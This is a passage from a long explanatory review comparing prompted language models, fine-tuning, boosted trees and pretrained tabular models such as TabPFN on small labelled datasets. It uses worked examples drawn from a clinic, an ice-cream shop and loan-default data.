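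Adding more examples to a prompt does not always help. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter model sorted software requirements slightly better than a fine-tuned model when its prompt contained 10 to 20 well-chosen examples. Some smaller models got worse as the number of examples grew, while the largest held steady or improved. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. Performance dropped sharply when the prompt contained more than 900 examples, but fine-tuned models kept improving with more data.

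If the clinic puts four messages of each class into the prompt, it still has 80 labelled messages for testing. With the other two methods, it needs most of its labels for training. It can still test on every message by training on 80, testing on the other 20, and repeating the process five times with a different 20 each time.

### From 100 labels to a handful of examples

Image researchers had been fine-tuning pretrained networks for years before anyone made it work reliably for text. A 2015 attempt needed millions of documents from the same field and overfitted with only 10,000 labelled examples. Howard and Ruder (2018) made fine-tuning reliable for text in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. Jeremy Howard worked at fast.ai, as did Thomas, who had argued in 2016 that people overrated large datasets.

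ULMFiT trains a text classifier in three stages. The first trains a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The second trains it further to predict words in texts of the kind to be classified, which requires no labels. The third adds a small classifier and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled examples. To keep the model from forgetting what it has learned, fine-tuning starts with only the last layer and adds the earlier ones one at a time, adjusting them less because they hold the most general knowledge.

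With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT was as accurate as a model trained from scratch on 1,000. With 100 labelled news articles, it matched a model trained from scratch on 2,000. When Howard and Ruder also trained ULMFiT on 50,000 unlabelled film reviews, 100 labelled reviews were enough to match a model trained from scratch on 10,000. The clinic may have an archive of old messages it could use in the same way. The benefit of pretraining shrank as labelled data grew. Pretraining cut the error from 10.67 percent to 5.69 percent on a set of about 5,500 questions, but only from 5.52 percent to 5.38 percent on 120,000 news articles.

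Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which could do many tasks without fine-tuning. It had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, roughly two thousand times as much text as the Wikipedia articles used to train ULMFiT. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per test in the prompt, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples.

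The best fine-tuned model still scored 89.0, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. But larger models gained more from examples in the prompt than smaller ones, which suggested that developers could further reduce users' need for data by training at a larger scale. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. Two years earlier, Marcus had used the example of "schmister" to argue that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a definition.

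### Prompted models against trained ones

By 2025 the practical choice was usually between prompting a large model and training a smaller one on the user's labels. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared these approaches on 32 datasets in eight languages. GPT-4 without examples was better at judging whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral than a classifier trained on all of the roughly 1,800 labelled tweets per language. On two other tasks, a small model fine-tuned on ten examples per class beat GPT-4 by more than five points, and on a task with 60 classes the two were about equal.

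*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares the methods on small labelled datasets. In the table, the prompted model had no examples in its prompt, but the researchers used the labels to correct its bias towards particular answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Prompt only | Classifier on features | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.9 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 92.4 |
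| News articles by topic | 88.0 | 84.1 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| Sentences, subjective or objective | 80.7 | 90.8 | 93.6 | 95.2 |

Labelled examples add little for "positive" and "negative", whose meanings are already clear. They help more in separating subjective from objective text, because that distinction depends partly on the annotators' judgment, which the model can learn from the examples.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* measured how quickly trained classifiers catch up with a prompted model as they get more labels. On one group of datasets, mostly about topics, a prompted model led the best of about 20 trained classifiers by 14.6 points when they had one label per class, 8.1 points with five and 1.1 points with 100. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions with many similar classes, the trained classifiers were already ahead with 20 labels per class. But on tweets and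 consumer complaints, the best trained classifier was still 16.4 points behind with 80 to 100. The clinic has 20 labels per class, so either approach could be more accurate. It could also use both. In one test with five labels per class, combining a prompted model with a trained classifier was more accurate than a prompt with examples.

Prompted models can also have an advantage on customer messages because similar wording can mean opposite things. "I'm switching to you" and "I'm switching to them" contain nearly the same words, and which of them is bad news depends on whose chatbot receives the message. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), classifiers that counted words and had learned from a few hundred examples were close to guessing on messages of this kind, while prompted models did far better.

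*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compares a prompted model called Jev with the methods that 24 published papers used to label, rate or rank texts. Jev is one of several models released by different companies in 2026 that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Given instructions but no labels, it matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on five of the six sets with two possible answers and none of the five with more than 300. It matched the original method on only four of the 38 sets where that method had learned from the task's own labels. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so the success rate on everyday tasks may well be higher.

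They then tried several ways of using 500 labelled training examples to close the remaining gap, on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short.

| Method | Typical share of the gap closed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| The same, plus an automatic search for better questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning a small language model | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
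| Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters, using LoRA | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

Fine-tuning a large model is clearly the most accurate choice, and an hour of computing is now cheap, but the labels cost more. Choosing between candidate versions took several hundred additional labels, so the search for better questions used between 876 and 1,500 in total, about ten times as many as the clinic has.

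Jev fell short most often because the annotators followed a rule that the class's name did not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, "Incitement to Violence" also covered praise for hate groups. Jev applied the name's literal meaning and labeled 85 posts, while the annotators labeled 150. The clinic might likewise have an unstated rule that any message in the two weeks after an operation is urgent. Writing the rule into the prompt should help, but added rules raised scores by only 2.5 points on average in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests. According to *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), some models follow a class's name even when the written definition contradicts it. A plainer name such as "call back today" may therefore help more than a longer definition.

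Evidence from clinics is mixed and less reliable. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) includes a test on invented messages from women who had recently had a caesarean. GPT-4o-mini, given no examples, sorted them by severity with 98.0 percent accuracy, against 97.5 percent for small models fine-tuned on messages of the same kind. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the messages, each to a specified severity, and real patients don't write that way. On a different set of invented messages, a very small prompted model scored 0.30 out of 1 for urgency and a fine-tuned one scored 0.81, so the size of the prompted model matters a lot.

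### Images

Users of image models have the same options. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on features from pretrained image models, with at most 16 pictures per class. One combination of models averaged about 87 percent accuracy on the validation pictures of ten datasets. Once the features were ready, training took a tenth of a second on a typical dataset and 4.5 seconds on one with 1,000 classes. The Baidu team's networks, trained from scratch, needed about 25 pictures per class just to beat random guessing.

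Models that handle both images and text have the further advantage that users can ask about a picture. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) used questions such as "What breed is that dog?" to extract features suited to the task. With four labelled pictures per class, the method beat the strongest alternatives on nine of 12 datasets.

In-context learning works for images too. The system in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) looked up labelled photographs similar to each new photograph of a wound and put them into the prompt. Several models matched or beat conventional fine-tuned classifiers, and most of the gain came from the first eight to ten labelled photographs. A hospital could add a new type of wound by adding labelled photographs, without retraining the model. But accuracy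 fell when none of the labelled photographs closely resembled the new one.

### When the task is unlike the pretraining data

Medical imaging provided early evidence that pretraining might not help everywhere. Hospital researchers had routinely started from networks trained on ImageNet, about a million everyday photographs. Those photographs usually have one obvious subject, whereas a doctor examining a picture of the retina looks for tiny red dots. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared pretrained networks with networks of the same design trained from scratch on about 200,000 retinal images. Each network was scored by how often it ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. A standard large network scored 96.7 percent with pretraining and 96.4 percent without. A network one-twentieth of the size scored 95.8 percent either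 way. Results on chest X-rays were mixed.

With that many images there was little room for improvement, so the team repeated the retina test with 5,000. Pretraining then raised the large network's score from 92.2 to 94.6 percent, while two smaller networks gained 0.3 points or less. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly compensates for using a network too large for the data. That explains much of the gain, but the pretrained large network still scored a point higher than the best small one trained from scratch. They also did not report a test with only a few hundred images, which is what the clinic would have.

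A later paper, *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024), reports that ImageNet features suit grey medical images, such as X-rays, particularly badly, while studies on colour images have had good results. It also notes that pretraining transfers better when its images resemble those in the task. The wound photographs fit this pattern because they are ordinary colour pictures, like many of those used to train general models.

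Languages with little text on the web pose a similar difficulty. *MELABenchv1* (2025) found that prompted models did much worse than small fine-tuned ones on most tasks in Maltese, although a single example in the prompt narrowed the gap. Vajjala and Shimangaud found large differences between languages with every method, and on most tasks the models did worst in Arabic. The task also matters. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned one at judging sentiment, but mostly did worse at sorting texts by genre, where the classes depend on specific guidelines. A clinic whose patients write in Maltese would therefore need more labels than one whose patients write in English, and would have fewer good models to choose from.

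### Knowledge that is not on the web

Public text doesn't contain a firm's price agreements or a clinic's rules for calling patients back. Andrew Ng's letter to readers, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, makes the more modest argument that adding specialised knowledge to a model is laborious. The first language models became general by learning from the public web, Ng writes, and progress became harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model competent in a niche of finance or healthcare, developers now have to find or generate a lot of data on that niche, remove poor and duplicate text, and rephrase the rest. To teach it a practical skill, they build simulated environments where it can practise. Ng calls this work piecemeal but expects it to keep producing rapid progress.

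Ng is describing work at the leading laboratories, which will do it for niches with many paying customers but not for one small firm's procedures. If those procedures fit on a few pages, the firm can put them in the prompt, which is far less work than what Ng describes. If they exist only in the habits of experienced staff, someone has to write them down or label enough cases to show them.

### Checking the answers

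A prompted model can sort messages without labels, but without them nobody can tell how well it does so. If the clinic tests one on its 80 spare messages and it gets 64 right, its estimated accuracy is 80 percent, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 71 to 89 percent. The uncertainty is greater for urgent messages, which matter most. Only 16 of the 80 are urgent, and if the model catches 14 of them, the true share it catches could be as low as 64 percent or as high as 97.

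Overall accuracy can also hide the most harmful errors. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* reports another test on invented messages, in which a fine-tuned network sorted emergency patients' complaints with 96 percent accuracy but found only 59 percent of the urgent ones. A regression on word counts had 81 percent accuracy but found 87 percent of the urgent complaints.

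On most of Buckmann and Hill's tasks, a small classifier trained on features needed 60 to 75 labels per class to beat GPT-4. Establishing with statistical confidence which was better took substantially more labels. They conclude that an organisation that checks a prompted model properly will also have enough labels to train a small classifier, so the prompted model saves less labelling than it appears to.

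### What becomes of Hanson's first claim

For text and images, whoever first trains a neural network still needs plentiful data, and the quantities involved have grown enormously since 2016. But an organisation that uses an already trained model can get results with 100 labels, and sometimes with none, that would have taken thousands of labels in 2016. The stronger claim, that neural networks are useful only for the very largest problems, is therefore false for these kinds of data.

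The remark about linear regression on cleaned-up data has held up better than the claim it supported. Buckmann and Hill's method is a simple regression on a modest table, which many firms could run on a single computer. But the table's columns come from a neural network trained on far more text than any of those firms could collect.

A model trained on other people's data is harder to reuse on the shop's spreadsheet than on text, because words mean much the same from one firm to another, while the meaning of a column of numbers can vary widely. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification*, Kang, Ram and colleagues (2026) got competitive results using a language model's features with up to 32 labelled rows, but mainly on tables whose column names and entries are meaningful text.

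## Spreadsheet data: decision trees, neural networks and pretrained table models

Most of what an ordinary firm records fits in a spreadsheet, with customers, orders or loans in the rows and facts about them in the columns. Hanson's 2016 essay dealt mainly with such data, and its case against neural networks was strongest there. Linear regression already worked well on tables, and firms that wanted more accuracy could use gradient-boosted trees, whereas no simple method worked well on photographs or free text. There was also no obvious way to pretrain a network for tables, because different firms' columns have so little in common.

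### How gradient boosting works

A decision tree sorts rows into groups using yes-or-no questions about their columns and predicts the same value for every row in a group. A single small tree is a crude model. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose the shop has records for only four weeks, and sales dropped in the hottest one because people stayed at home. The program works as follows:

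1. It predicts the average, 400 tubs, for every week. The errors (actual sales minus predicted sales) are −90, +50, +85 and −45.
2. It tries every way of splitting the weeks by temperature and keeps the split whose group averages come closest to these errors. The best question is whether the week was colder than 15 degrees. The average error is −90 for the one cold week and +30 for the other three.
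3. It adds half of each average to the predictions, so that no single tree has too much influence. The cold week's prediction falls to 355 and the others rise to 415.
4. It fits a second tree to the new errors, which are −45, +35, +70 and −60. The best question is now whether the week was hotter than 33 degrees. The average error is −60 for the hot week and +20 for the rest, and the program again adds half.

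| Temperature | Tubs sold | First prediction | After one tree | After two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 310 | 400 | 355 | 365 |
| 20° | 450 | 400 | 415 | 425 |
| 28° | 485 | 400 | 415 | 425 |
| 38° | 355 | 400 | 415 | 385 |

The average size of the error falls from 67.5 tubs to 52.5 and then to 42.5. The second tree makes the prediction for the coldest week slightly worse, and a later tree would correct that. For a new week at 35 degrees, the model predicts 400 + 15 − 30 = 385 tubs. It captures the drop in extreme heat automatically, whereas linear regression needed somebody to add a column for very hot weeks.

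Widely used programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost typically build a hundred or more trees, each with several questions, and take smaller steps. "Gradient" refers to the direction in which the predictions should move to reduce the error fastest. With squared errors, that direction is the list of remaining errors, as in the example. With other measures, the program calculates the direction and fits the next tree to it. Enough trees would reproduce all four weeks exactly, so gradient boosting can overfit too. Users normally stop adding trees when the error on held-back rows stops falling.

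Decision trees suit tables for several reasons. A split depends only on how the values in a column rank, so a few enormous purchases do not distort the model. The trees rarely split on a column that does not help with prediction. A single split can also capture a sudden change, such as customers buying much more once an order qualifies for free delivery.

### Trees against networks in 2022 and 2023

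In a widely read 2022 paper, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree-based models with deep learning on 45 typical tabular datasets, each with about 10,000 training rows. The tree-based models performed better, even after extensive tuning of both. The researchers then altered the data to find out why.

When the researchers smoothed out the relationship between the columns and the label, trees lost much of their advantage. Networks tend to fit smooth curves, while relationships in real tables often contain jumps. Adding uninformative columns hurt the standard networks more than the trees, and removing such columns narrowed the gap. They also replaced the original columns with mixtures of them, such as a weighted sum of temperature and promotion. This hurt the trees badly and reversed the ranking. In a real table each column usually means something by itself. A tree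 uses columns one at a time, but an ordinary network mixes them from the first layer and has to learn from the data which ones to keep apart.

A year later, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets and found a much smaller gap between trees and networks. On many of the datasets, boosted trees and networks performed almost equally well, or a little tuning of the trees mattered more than the choice between the two. Trees did better on larger datasets and on irregular ones, such as those with very skewed columns. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which these patterns depended heavily on the experimental setup and disappeared under a better procedure.

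In 2023, a firm with spreadsheet data had little reason to train a neural network from scratch. The network would usually perform no better than boosted trees, which were faster and easier to use. Hanson's advice was still sound for tables, although the best alternative to a neural network was boosted trees rather than linear regression.

### A network trained on invented tables

Nearly all the networks in those comparisons learned from scratch on each dataset. The exception was TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables that Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023. It did best on average among the 19 algorithms in McElfresh and colleagues' study. Tables lack common content, so TabPFN learns from artificial tables, which a program can produce without limit.

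The program makes each table from a new random system of causes and effects, in which each variable is a random function of a few others plus some noise. It runs the system many times to produce rows, picks some of the variables as columns and one as the label, and hides the label in some rows. The network predicts the hidden labels from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The 2025 version of TabPFN was trained on about 130 million such tables.

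None of these tables is about ice cream or loans, but the network can reuse general patterns from them, such as effects that level off, columns that matter only in combination, and many columns that do not matter at all. The shop would give TabPFN its 104 past weeks with their sales, plus next week's row with the sales left blank. TabPFN is a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each part of the input draws on the other parts in proportion to their estimated relevance. It produces the forecast in a single pass without changing its weights, just as a language model's weights stay fixed when a user puts examples into the prompt.

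Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, explain why this can work. TabPFN approximates a Bayesian prediction, which considers every process that might have produced the table and weights each one by how plausible it is given the data:

p(y\* | x\*, D) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the table of labelled rows, x\* the new row and y\* its unknown label. Each φ is one possible process. The first factor under the integral is that process's prediction for the new row, and the second is the probability of the process given the table.

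Suppose the shop's sales can follow only one of two processes. Under the first they keep rising with the temperature, and under the second they fall once it gets very hot. Both seem equally likely at the start, but the past weeks' sales are four times as probable under the second, so its weight rises to 80 percent and the first's falls to 20. If next week will be very hot, and the first process predicts 540 tubs and the second 380, the Bayesian forecast is 0.8 × 380 + 0.2 × 540 = 412 tubs.

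Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a realistic range of processes, so TabPFN approximates it. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The average penalty over all the artificial tables is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the Bayesian ones, so training moves the network towards them. The approximate Bayesian calculation is therefore done once, in advance, for every user. The result is trustworthy only for a real table that resembles the artificial ones, and establishing that requires testing on real data.

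### From a thousand rows to a million

The first TabPFN could process only about 1,000 rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., *Nature*, January 2025) introduced a second version that could also predict quantities and handle missing values. It outperformed boosted trees across a large collection of datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Later versions raised the limits quickly. The figures in the table come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops the model.

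| Version | Rows | Columns | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

According to Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 could take a million rows with 200 columns or 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, but not a million rows with 2,000 columns.

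*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) described a competing open model from the French research institute Inria. The model condenses each row into one list of numbers before comparing rows, which saves a great deal of computing. Its pretraining used about 35 million artificial tables and took the equivalent of 24.5 days on a single high-end graphics processor. A university group could afford this, unlike the pretraining of a large language model. Without any tuning, TabICLv2 outperformed a TabPFN-2.5 system that used tuning, extra training on real tables and averaging over several models.

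Such models are usually compared on TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 carefully chosen datasets. It ranks models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model gains points by beating others on the same dataset. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of beating the lower-rated model on a dataset. The scale is set so that random forest, an older tree method, has a rating of 1,000 with its standard settings.

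In September 2026 Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on the leaderboard, but by 16 November it no longer did. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) lists Seldon fourth of 109 entries on that date, with a rating of 1,904. The models ahead of it included two newer pretrained models, LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular. Seldon won more than half of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5, according to the same report. LimiX-2-1016 led Seldon by only 94 points, which implies winning about 63 percent of comparisons with it, and the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap.

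Boosted trees are clearly no longer first on this leaderboard. But Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that was only slightly better on every dataset would have a very high rating. A firm would have to compare the models' accuracy to see whether the difference matters to it.

### Predicting which borrowers will default

Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods for predicting which borrowers would default, a problem for which lenders have used simple models for decades. Their 14 datasets ranged in size from 1,000 to 532,428 loans. They tuned the conventional methods separately for each dataset, trying 20 settings each time, but used the pretrained models without tuning. They declare no competing interests, whereas developers of pretrained models wrote or helped to write several of the other comparisons.

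The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Raghu and colleagues also used for their retinal scans but reported as a percentage. Here, AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

TabPFN-3 came first with an average of 0.764, followed by three other pretrained models. CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3 beat it on 13 of the 14 datasets, and its average lead across all 14 was 0.0148. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 would therefore rank about 15 more pairs correctly than CatBoost. On half of the datasets, the difference was less than 0.01, the limit the researchers had set for practical equivalence. Their statistical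 analysis gave a 57 percent probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost by more than that limit, and a 43 percent probability that the two are practically equivalent.

Logistic regression, the traditional method in lending, scored 0.715. A lender that still uses it would gain more than twice as much by switching to boosted trees as by then switching to TabPFN-3. Pretraining alone did not guarantee a good score, since the original TabPFN scored 0.703, worse than logistic regression. The best network trained from scratch tied with CatBoost.

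Baesens and colleagues also tested 27 methods on seven datasets to see how well they predicted the share of a loan that a bank loses after a default. The pretrained models had a larger lead on this task. TabPFN-3 explained 54 percent of the variation in losses, and CatBoost explained 49 percent.

To test the effect of dataset size directly, the researchers cut nine of the large default datasets and four of the loss datasets to smaller samples. In another experiment, they removed defaulters from six datasets until defaults were very rare. The loss figures in the table are shares of variation explained, and the others are AUC.

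| Experiment | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Default, 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 |
| Default, 30,000 loans | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| Loss after default, 130 loans | 0.449 | 0.325 |
| Loss after default, 4,600 loans | 0.576 | 0.550 |
| 15 percent of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| 0.25 percent of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 |

The lead was largest when the data contained few loans or few defaults. When defaults were rarest, CatBoost did worse than logistic regression, which scored 0.689.

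The full datasets showed a similar tendency. TabPFN-3 improved on CatBoost's score by 4.4 percent on a dataset of 1,225 loans and by 0.2 percent on one of 80,000. CatBoost did better on only one dataset, which had more than 300,000 loans. But TabPFN-3's largest relative improvement, 5.9 percent, was on a dataset of 100,000 loans, and the researchers warn that 14 datasets differing in many other ways cannot establish the effect of size. The experiments with reduced samples are better evidence because only the number of loans changes, but a random sample from a large lender's records may not resemble a small lender's records.

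TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points. CatBoost tended to overestimate it by a similar amount, and logistic regression was almost exactly right. TabPFN-3's error hardly matters to a lender that only wants to rank applicants. But a bank that used its probabilities to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans would set aside too little, unless it first corrected them against its actual default rate.

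### Why small tables gain the most

Hanson and Marcus both expected neural networks to do relatively better as datasets grow. That is still broadly true of networks trained from scratch, but in the loan data, pretrained table models had their largest advantage over boosted trees on the smallest samples.

The Bayesian account explains this well. Boosted trees start with few assumptions and have to learn almost everything about the relationship from the firm's own rows, whereas TabPFN starts with a large stock of possible relationships and needs the rows mainly to tell which of them fit. Good prior assumptions help a lot with 100 rows, because many different relationships are compatible with so little data. They matter much less with 100,000 rows, which rule out nearly all of those relationships.

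Very large tables also cause technical problems. A transformer spreads its attention over all the labelled rows, so as they multiply, the few relevant ones can receive too little. Qu and colleagues demonstrated this by hiding a single relevant row among a growing number of irrelevant ones. With standard attention, accuracy collapsed at 15,000 irrelevant rows, but a correction that sharpens the attention as the table grows kept it at 100 percent. Their largest training tables had only 60,000 rows, so a table with a million is also far larger than any the model was trained on. These limits, which developers are gradually removing, may explain part of the shrinking lead.

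For text and images, pretraining moved the need for data from the user to the model's maker. The makers of the leading table models needed a good program for inventing tables and enough computing power to train on them, but not a large collection of real data. Neural networks can therefore work without anyone having a very large real dataset for spreadsheet data, the kind Hanson had most in mind.

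### Where trees still win

Pretrained models lead on TabArena, but they do not win on every table. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,030 datasets, about 60 times as many as TabArena. It compares the best result from each family of methods on the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN v2. Boosted trees won on 31.6 percent of these datasets, networks trained from scratch on 33.9 percent and TabPFN on 34.5 percent.

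This near tie probably understates what pretrained models can do now. The test included only one, TabPFN v2, which dates from early 2025. The other two families had several members each, and picking the best result after the fact favours a family with more members. When the researchers ranked the models individually, TabPFN had the best average rank. But they ran all the methods with default settings, and tuning might have helped the trees and the other networks. They also used a language model to select suitable datasets and identify the labels, which made their collection much larger than TabArena's but less carefully checked.

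The three families did best on different kinds of table. The datasets where TabPFN won had an average of 2,773 rows, compared with 6,144 for trees and 8,260 for the other networks. The other networks also did well where many columns contained categories, such as product types, rather than numbers. Trees did best where the columns were more skewed, as when most customers spend a little and a few spend a great deal, which fits the way trees split on the order of values. Trees also seemed to do better on columns with more extreme values, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

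A firm cannot safely turn such averages into a rule for choosing a method. Herre and colleagues calculated hundreds of characteristics for each of the 51 TabArena datasets and looked for any that reliably accompanied an advantage for trees or for networks. None passed their statistical checks. One characteristic accompanied an advantage for pretrained models over all others, but using it to choose the method for an unseen dataset worked no better than always choosing the kind of model that wins more often. With only 51 datasets, they could easily have missed a real but modest pattern. For now, it is practical to try both methods on held-back rows, which takes minutes on a small table.

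Newer models also lack some of the weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022. Some developers now include artificial tables whose labels come from decision trees in the training data, so that the network learns about sudden jumps. Neuralk-AI tested ten pretrained models on artificial tables of 2,000 rows, each with one difficulty. Adding 500 columns of noise lowered the models' accuracy, measured against the best possible, by between 0.3 and 4.3 percent. When the label switched back and forth rapidly as one column increased, Seldon was right 91.7 percent of the time, close to the maximum of 94.5, but TabICLv2 did no better than guessing. Neuralk-AI designed these tests itself and did not run trees on them, so the results show that pretrained models differ a great deal from one another, but not how they compare with trees.

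### New branches, later years and very large tables

Most comparisons, including the one on loans, choose the test rows at random from the same table as the training rows. This is appropriate if the new cases will resemble the old ones. A chain of shops that wants to forecast sales at a branch it has not yet opened should leave all records of some branches out of the training data and test the model on those branches. A shop that wants to forecast next year's sales should train on earlier years and test on later ones. In both cases, a random split would let the model train on the same branches or months it is tested on, so its score would be too high.

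*Beyond IID* (2026), a paper by Lennart Purucker and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference, includes all three kinds of test. ("IID" means independent and identically distributed, the usual label for data that suits a random split.) The researchers went through 1,128 datasets and kept 142, each with between 100 and a million training rows. They compared three pretrained models with eight conventional ones, trying 25 settings for the conventional ones.

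The pretrained models significantly outperformed all others on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20 percent. On the remaining 42 datasets they clearly lost. They were strongest on tables with up to 10,000 rows and random splits, and weakest on very large tables and on groups absent from the training data, such as new branches, where conventional methods still dominated.

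Drift, the gradual change in the world after the training data were collected, mattered less than it first appeared. Pretrained models trailed on tests that trained on earlier periods and predicted later ones, but 57 percent of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8 percent of the others. After adjustment for size, the disadvantage over time was no longer statistically significant. The only clear problems left were very large tables and groups absent from the training data. However, fewer than 40 of the 142 datasets used anything other than a random split, so the comparison could have missed a moderate weakness over time. A tie with boosted trees also does not mean that either method copes well with drift, since both may get worse as customers and prices change.

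*Beyond IID* has several authors who work for Prior Labs or helped develop TabPFN or TabICLv2, and one of TabICLv2's developers also helped develop RealMLP, a competing conventional method. If anything, the authors' interest in the outcome makes the unfavourable findings more convincing. The paper also reports that its own preparation of the grouped data put one TabPFN version at a disadvantage.

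Prior Labs has since tested TabPFN-3.5 on a selection of splits from the same datasets and reports first place overall. For tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods on unseen groups and later periods. The comparison is not exact, because the company did not follow the original procedure for some of the grouped data. Across tables of all sizes, tuned conventional methods were still ahead on unseen groups, later periods and large datasets. The strongest of these methods were neural networks trained from scratch, rather than boosted trees. This fits the old expectation that such networks need plenty of data.

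### Test tables that a model has already met

A pretrained model could score well just because its training included the test data. This cannot happen directly with models trained only on artificial tables, such as TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. Baesens and colleagues checked the two models in their study that had been trained on real tables. They found that one model's training had included one of their loan datasets, and the other's had included reduced versions of two different ones. Neither model was among the leaders, and neither did noticeably better on the datasets from its training.

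Indirect contact with the test data is harder to rule out. Developers try many designs, see which ones do well on public datasets, and release the best. TabArena compares 109 entries on the same 51 tables, so some of the differences at the top may reflect a good fit to those particular tables. The loan study is somewhat less exposed to this problem because seven of its 21 datasets are private, including five of its seven datasets on losses.

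### Running costs

Boosted trees take effort to tune but then need little computation to make predictions. Pretrained models need no training by the user, and in *Beyond IID* fitting them took much less computation in total than tuning the conventional methods. But for each prediction, a large network must process the new row together with the labelled ones. Among the ten best entries on TabArena, the typical time to predict 1,000 rows ranged from under 0.1 seconds to more than 8 seconds, according to Neuralk-AI. Qu and colleagues needed 450 seconds and up to 50 gigabytes of graphics processor memory for a table with a million rows and 500 columns.

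Prediction speed would matter a great deal to a card company that has to approve thousands of payments a second. Some models save time by processing the labelled rows once and storing the result, which lets TabPFN-3.5 score a new row in well under a second. For a firm that scores a few hundred customers a week, the licence may matter more than the speed. Neuralk-AI allows businesses to use its small model internally but restricts the larger Seldon to non-commercial research. Prior Labs offers its most accurate version only as an online service, so a firm would have to send its data to another company.

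The shop's costs would be negligible, but its 104 weeks are at the bottom of the range these studies cover. After holding back some weeks for testing, it would have fewer than 100 to learn from, and *Beyond IID* excluded tables that small. In the loan experiments, results for predicting defaults were erratic on the smallest samples, although TabPFN-3 already had a clear lead in predicting losses with 130 loans. The shop's weeks also form a time series, and *Beyond IID* left out forecasting tasks of that kind because they need different testing methods.

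## Clinical, scientific and time-series prediction with few records

Researchers in medicine, the laboratory sciences and forecasting have long had their own arguments about how much data a flexible method needs, because they get their data in different ways. A hospital may see a rare complication only ten times a year, a biologist has to pay for every experiment, and a shop gains another row of data every week at no cost.

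### Events per variable

When the outcome is yes or no, a model's accuracy depends heavily on how many examples it has of the rarer answer. Suppose the clinic has records of 1,000 operations, 50 of which led to an infection, and wants to predict infections from ten facts about each patient. Statisticians call the infections "events" and the facts "variables", so the clinic has five events per variable. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* gives the usual rule of thumb as at least ten. To meet it, the clinic would need 2,000 operations, and more if its researchers had tried other variables and dropped them, because those count too.

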